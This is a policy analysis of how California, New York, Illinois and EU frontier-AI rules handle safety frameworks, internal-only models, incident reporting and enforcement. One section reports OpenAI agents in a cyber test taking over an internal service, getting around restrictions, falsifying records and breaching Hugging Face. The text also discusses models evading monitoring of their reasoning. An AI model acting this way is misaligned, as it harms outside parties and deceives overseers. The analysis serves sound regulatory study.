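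The EU's Code asks for much more detail about capability. A Model Report should contain every test result relevant to systemic risk, explain how testers elicited the model's abilities, and include at least five random samples of input and output from each relevant test. An expert at the AI Office, the Commission body that receives these reports, might therefore notice that the testers used a clumsy prompt or spent too little time. A state official who gets only a summary probably couldn't detect a measurement gap this way. The company should also update the report if new tools, further training or more computing power materially change what the model can do.

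Whistleblower protection has limits too. California's new rules protect staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These staff can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but the rules do not mention journalists. Older California law protects other employees who report violations, but an engineer who knows only that the company is lawfully using an unusually strong model may have no violation to report.

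### Separate documents for compliance

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a separate document for this purpose instead of relying on their existing frameworks.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is its official framework under California law and the public summary of its EU framework. It defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the company's Preparedness Framework. But it reuses the Preparedness Framework's thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons almost word for word, renaming High to Tier 2 and Critical to Tier 3.

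OpenAI's legal document also sets three levels for loss of control, while its older Preparedness Framework has none for misalignment. A model reaches the second level if it performs like an expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI calls these levels exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

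OpenAI doesn't list the safeguards each tier requires. The EU Code asks for a high-level description of those safeguards in the full framework, so the AI Office may have details that the public summary lacks.

OpenAI's document covers internal models only "in some cases", which it doesn't specify, and only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. California's law requires a framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The word "including" makes circumvention one example of the risks a framework must address, but OpenAI's wording seems to leave out the others, such as an employee using an internal model to plan an attack. OpenAI may handle that risk elsewhere, since the document also describes screening staff and monitoring for unusual activity.

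Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. According to its announcement, the framework set tiers for assessing models, and the risks it covered included cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage, and loss of control. So Anthropic still had written tiers for cyber ability after it dropped the subject from its Responsible Scaling Policy two months later. SB 53 effectively required this, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

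OpenAI's two documents make it harder to know which of its promises are legally binding. California can fine a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a rule on misalignment safeguards in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI now says that document includes practices that go beyond the law, and the Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent rule. If the same dispute arose today, OpenAI could argue that it had broken only a voluntary promise. The state could reply that the two documents together describe OpenAI's practices, as OpenAI itself writes, or that the public promise OpenAI broke was a misleading statement.

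### A strong model that only staff use

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it on 7 April 2026. None of the four regimes clearly requires a company to tell the public about a model at this stage.

California requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" without the office's approval. If Anthropic had sent a summary on 23 February, the day before staff began using Mythos Preview, the next one would have been due around 23 May, more than six weeks after the announcement. With a different starting date, officials might have heard about the model in March.

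The law sets no minimum content for these summaries. It doesn't directly require a company to assess each internal model, although the company's framework must describe how it assesses the risk from internal use. A summary could reveal a disclosure gap to the state, but a company could also describe the risk as low without mentioning how much stronger the new model was than the public ones.

Anthropic had given some customers early access to the model by 26 March. Under California law, it should already have published a report if those customers were using the model for their own work, but not if they were mainly helping to evaluate it, because the model would not yet have been deployed. The April release to selected organisations looks more clearly like a deployment, since they used the model to find flaws in their own software. The system card that Anthropic published with that release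 can serve as the required report.

New York and Illinois will have nearly the same rules in 2027. In New York, a state office must approve any schedule other than three months, which gives officials some control over the delay. Illinois's law doesn't make clear whether its agency must approve the schedule or only later updates. From 2028, Illinois's auditors will also check whether a company sent its summaries, though an annual audit could come long after the model's release.

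In the EU, a developer following the Code gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. The AI Act separately requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's capability condition, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets this condition based on the computing power used to train it, so the duty could arise before training ends. A notification would reveal that a very large model was coming, but not what it could do. The Act's preamble exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether this exempts a model that writes much of the code for a company's products.

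Officials could also learn of a gap from the Code's Model Reports, which should describe how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ in their capabilities. Companies normally have to update these reports every six months for their most capable public models. An honest report on Claude Opus 4.6 might therefore have given the AI Office some warning of Mythos Preview.

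### A research model that attacks another company

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during a cyber test. Most of them ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Only the Californian and European rules applied at the time.

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". Three of the term's four definitions seem not to cover a capability gap. Two require a death or an injury. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

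The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and falsified some records, which might count as deception. The definition excludes behaviour during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but that exclusion probably shouldn't apply, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of the company or attacks on outsiders. OpenAI could still argue that the agents aimed to break through security, not to deceive anyone.

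New York and Illinois use the same definition but have shorter deadlines. The EU Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and does not require deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The table shows what the deadlines would have been if all four regimes had applied in July and the events had qualified. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service. On 20 July, it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, which had begun on 11 July.

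| Regime | Recipient | Due if the clock started on 5 July | Due if it started on 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 20 July | 4 August |
| New York | An office of the Department of Financial Services | 8 July | 23 July |
| Illinois | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 8 July | 23 July |
| EU Code | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 10 July | 25 July |

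Going by the dates on the left, a 72-hour report about the internal takeover would have reached officials three days before the attack on Hugging Face. Officials might not have prevented the attack, but they could have asked why OpenAI was resuming the tests on 7 July. A report under California's 15-day deadline would have come too late. However, the takeover alone probably did not meet the states' definition.

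EU law is also unclear about incidents that happen before a model's release. The Code's signatories promise to report incidents across a model's whole lifecycle, including development before release. But the AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The research prototype could be excluded on this basis. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a product, also took part in the attack, so OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the whole incident was outside the Act.

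OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any of the deadlines counted from 20 July had passed. But none of these incident rules would have required it to tell the public, or even Hugging Face. The public will get only anonymised statistics, in annual reports that begin in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The rules cover so few companies that readers may be able to guess who was involved, but they will learn little about the model.

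### Enforcement so far

No fine under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026, over the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation or anything else. In Europe, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and model recalls among the Commission's powers, but the Commission could not use them until 2 August 2026. The July breach therefore occurred after the EU's duties took effect but before the Commission could enforce them.

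The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has taken the most visible action, under older consumer protection law. In October, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and sent similar demands to people at other AI companies.

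The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive practices without deciding whether an event was a critical safety incident. It can also obtain internal assessments that a company left out of its public documents. These could expose a disclosure gap if they differ from what the company told customers, but the FTC's powers are less useful for a model that the company never mentioned.

Future laws could have the same difficulty with tests as SB 53. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act exempts structured testing, which is sensible because developers need to see dangerous behaviour under controlled conditions. But the July attack began in a structured test, so an exemption should end once a model reaches systems outside the test environment.

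### Secrecy, cost and rules that companies write themselves

California's legislators said reports should be confidential because information about incidents, internal models and employees' concerns could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is convincing for an unpatched flaw or the details of a company's defences, but less so for the fact that a company is using a model well beyond its public ones. Anthropic disclosed that it was doing this in August 2026, without naming the models. The states could require a similar notice and keep the details confidential.

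Companies and their lawyers also object to the burden. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns in its guide *EU AI Act* that the Code's requirements may conflict with companies' existing processes, and that its criteria for reporting serious incidents are unclear. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws, though these are fairly uniform so far. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the three states use the same core template. Each state also lets a company meet its incident-reporting duty by following an approved federal standard, if one exists. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, quoted in the Springfield Business Journal, said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

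Both the cost and the American fines look modest relative to the size of the companies. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to face one. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, it is 0.01%, while the EU could fine the same company up to $300 million. A large developer might reasonably worry more about the publicity than about an American fine.

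The more serious objection is that companies write the rules they must follow. Just Security argues that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires substantive safeguards or lets a regulator halt a release, and that EU law is binding but vague about how much a company must reduce a risk. A company could leave a dangerous ability out of its thresholds and still comply with its own framework. The state laws require a framework to address catastrophic risks, but they let the company set the level of each threshold.

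Illinois's audits are a partial answer. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as a move from transparency to independent verification. Auditors can see unredacted documents, and a company can't make their pay depend on the result. But they check whether the company has substantially complied with its duties, not whether its thresholds are sensible or its models are stronger than the tests indicate. If Heron's developer had followed its single rule about public release, an auditor could report that it complied with its framework even while programmers used the model without filters. Officials may not see the full audit report, because the act gives it to them "with redactions", although another clause refers to unredacted copies in their possession.

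A proposal in Just Security would let regulators test a model and pause its release if it crosses a predefined line. This would have given the government a say over Mythos Preview's release. But the power would begin only when a developer wanted to make a model broadly available, so it would not have applied while Anthropic's staff were using the model, or to the OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face.
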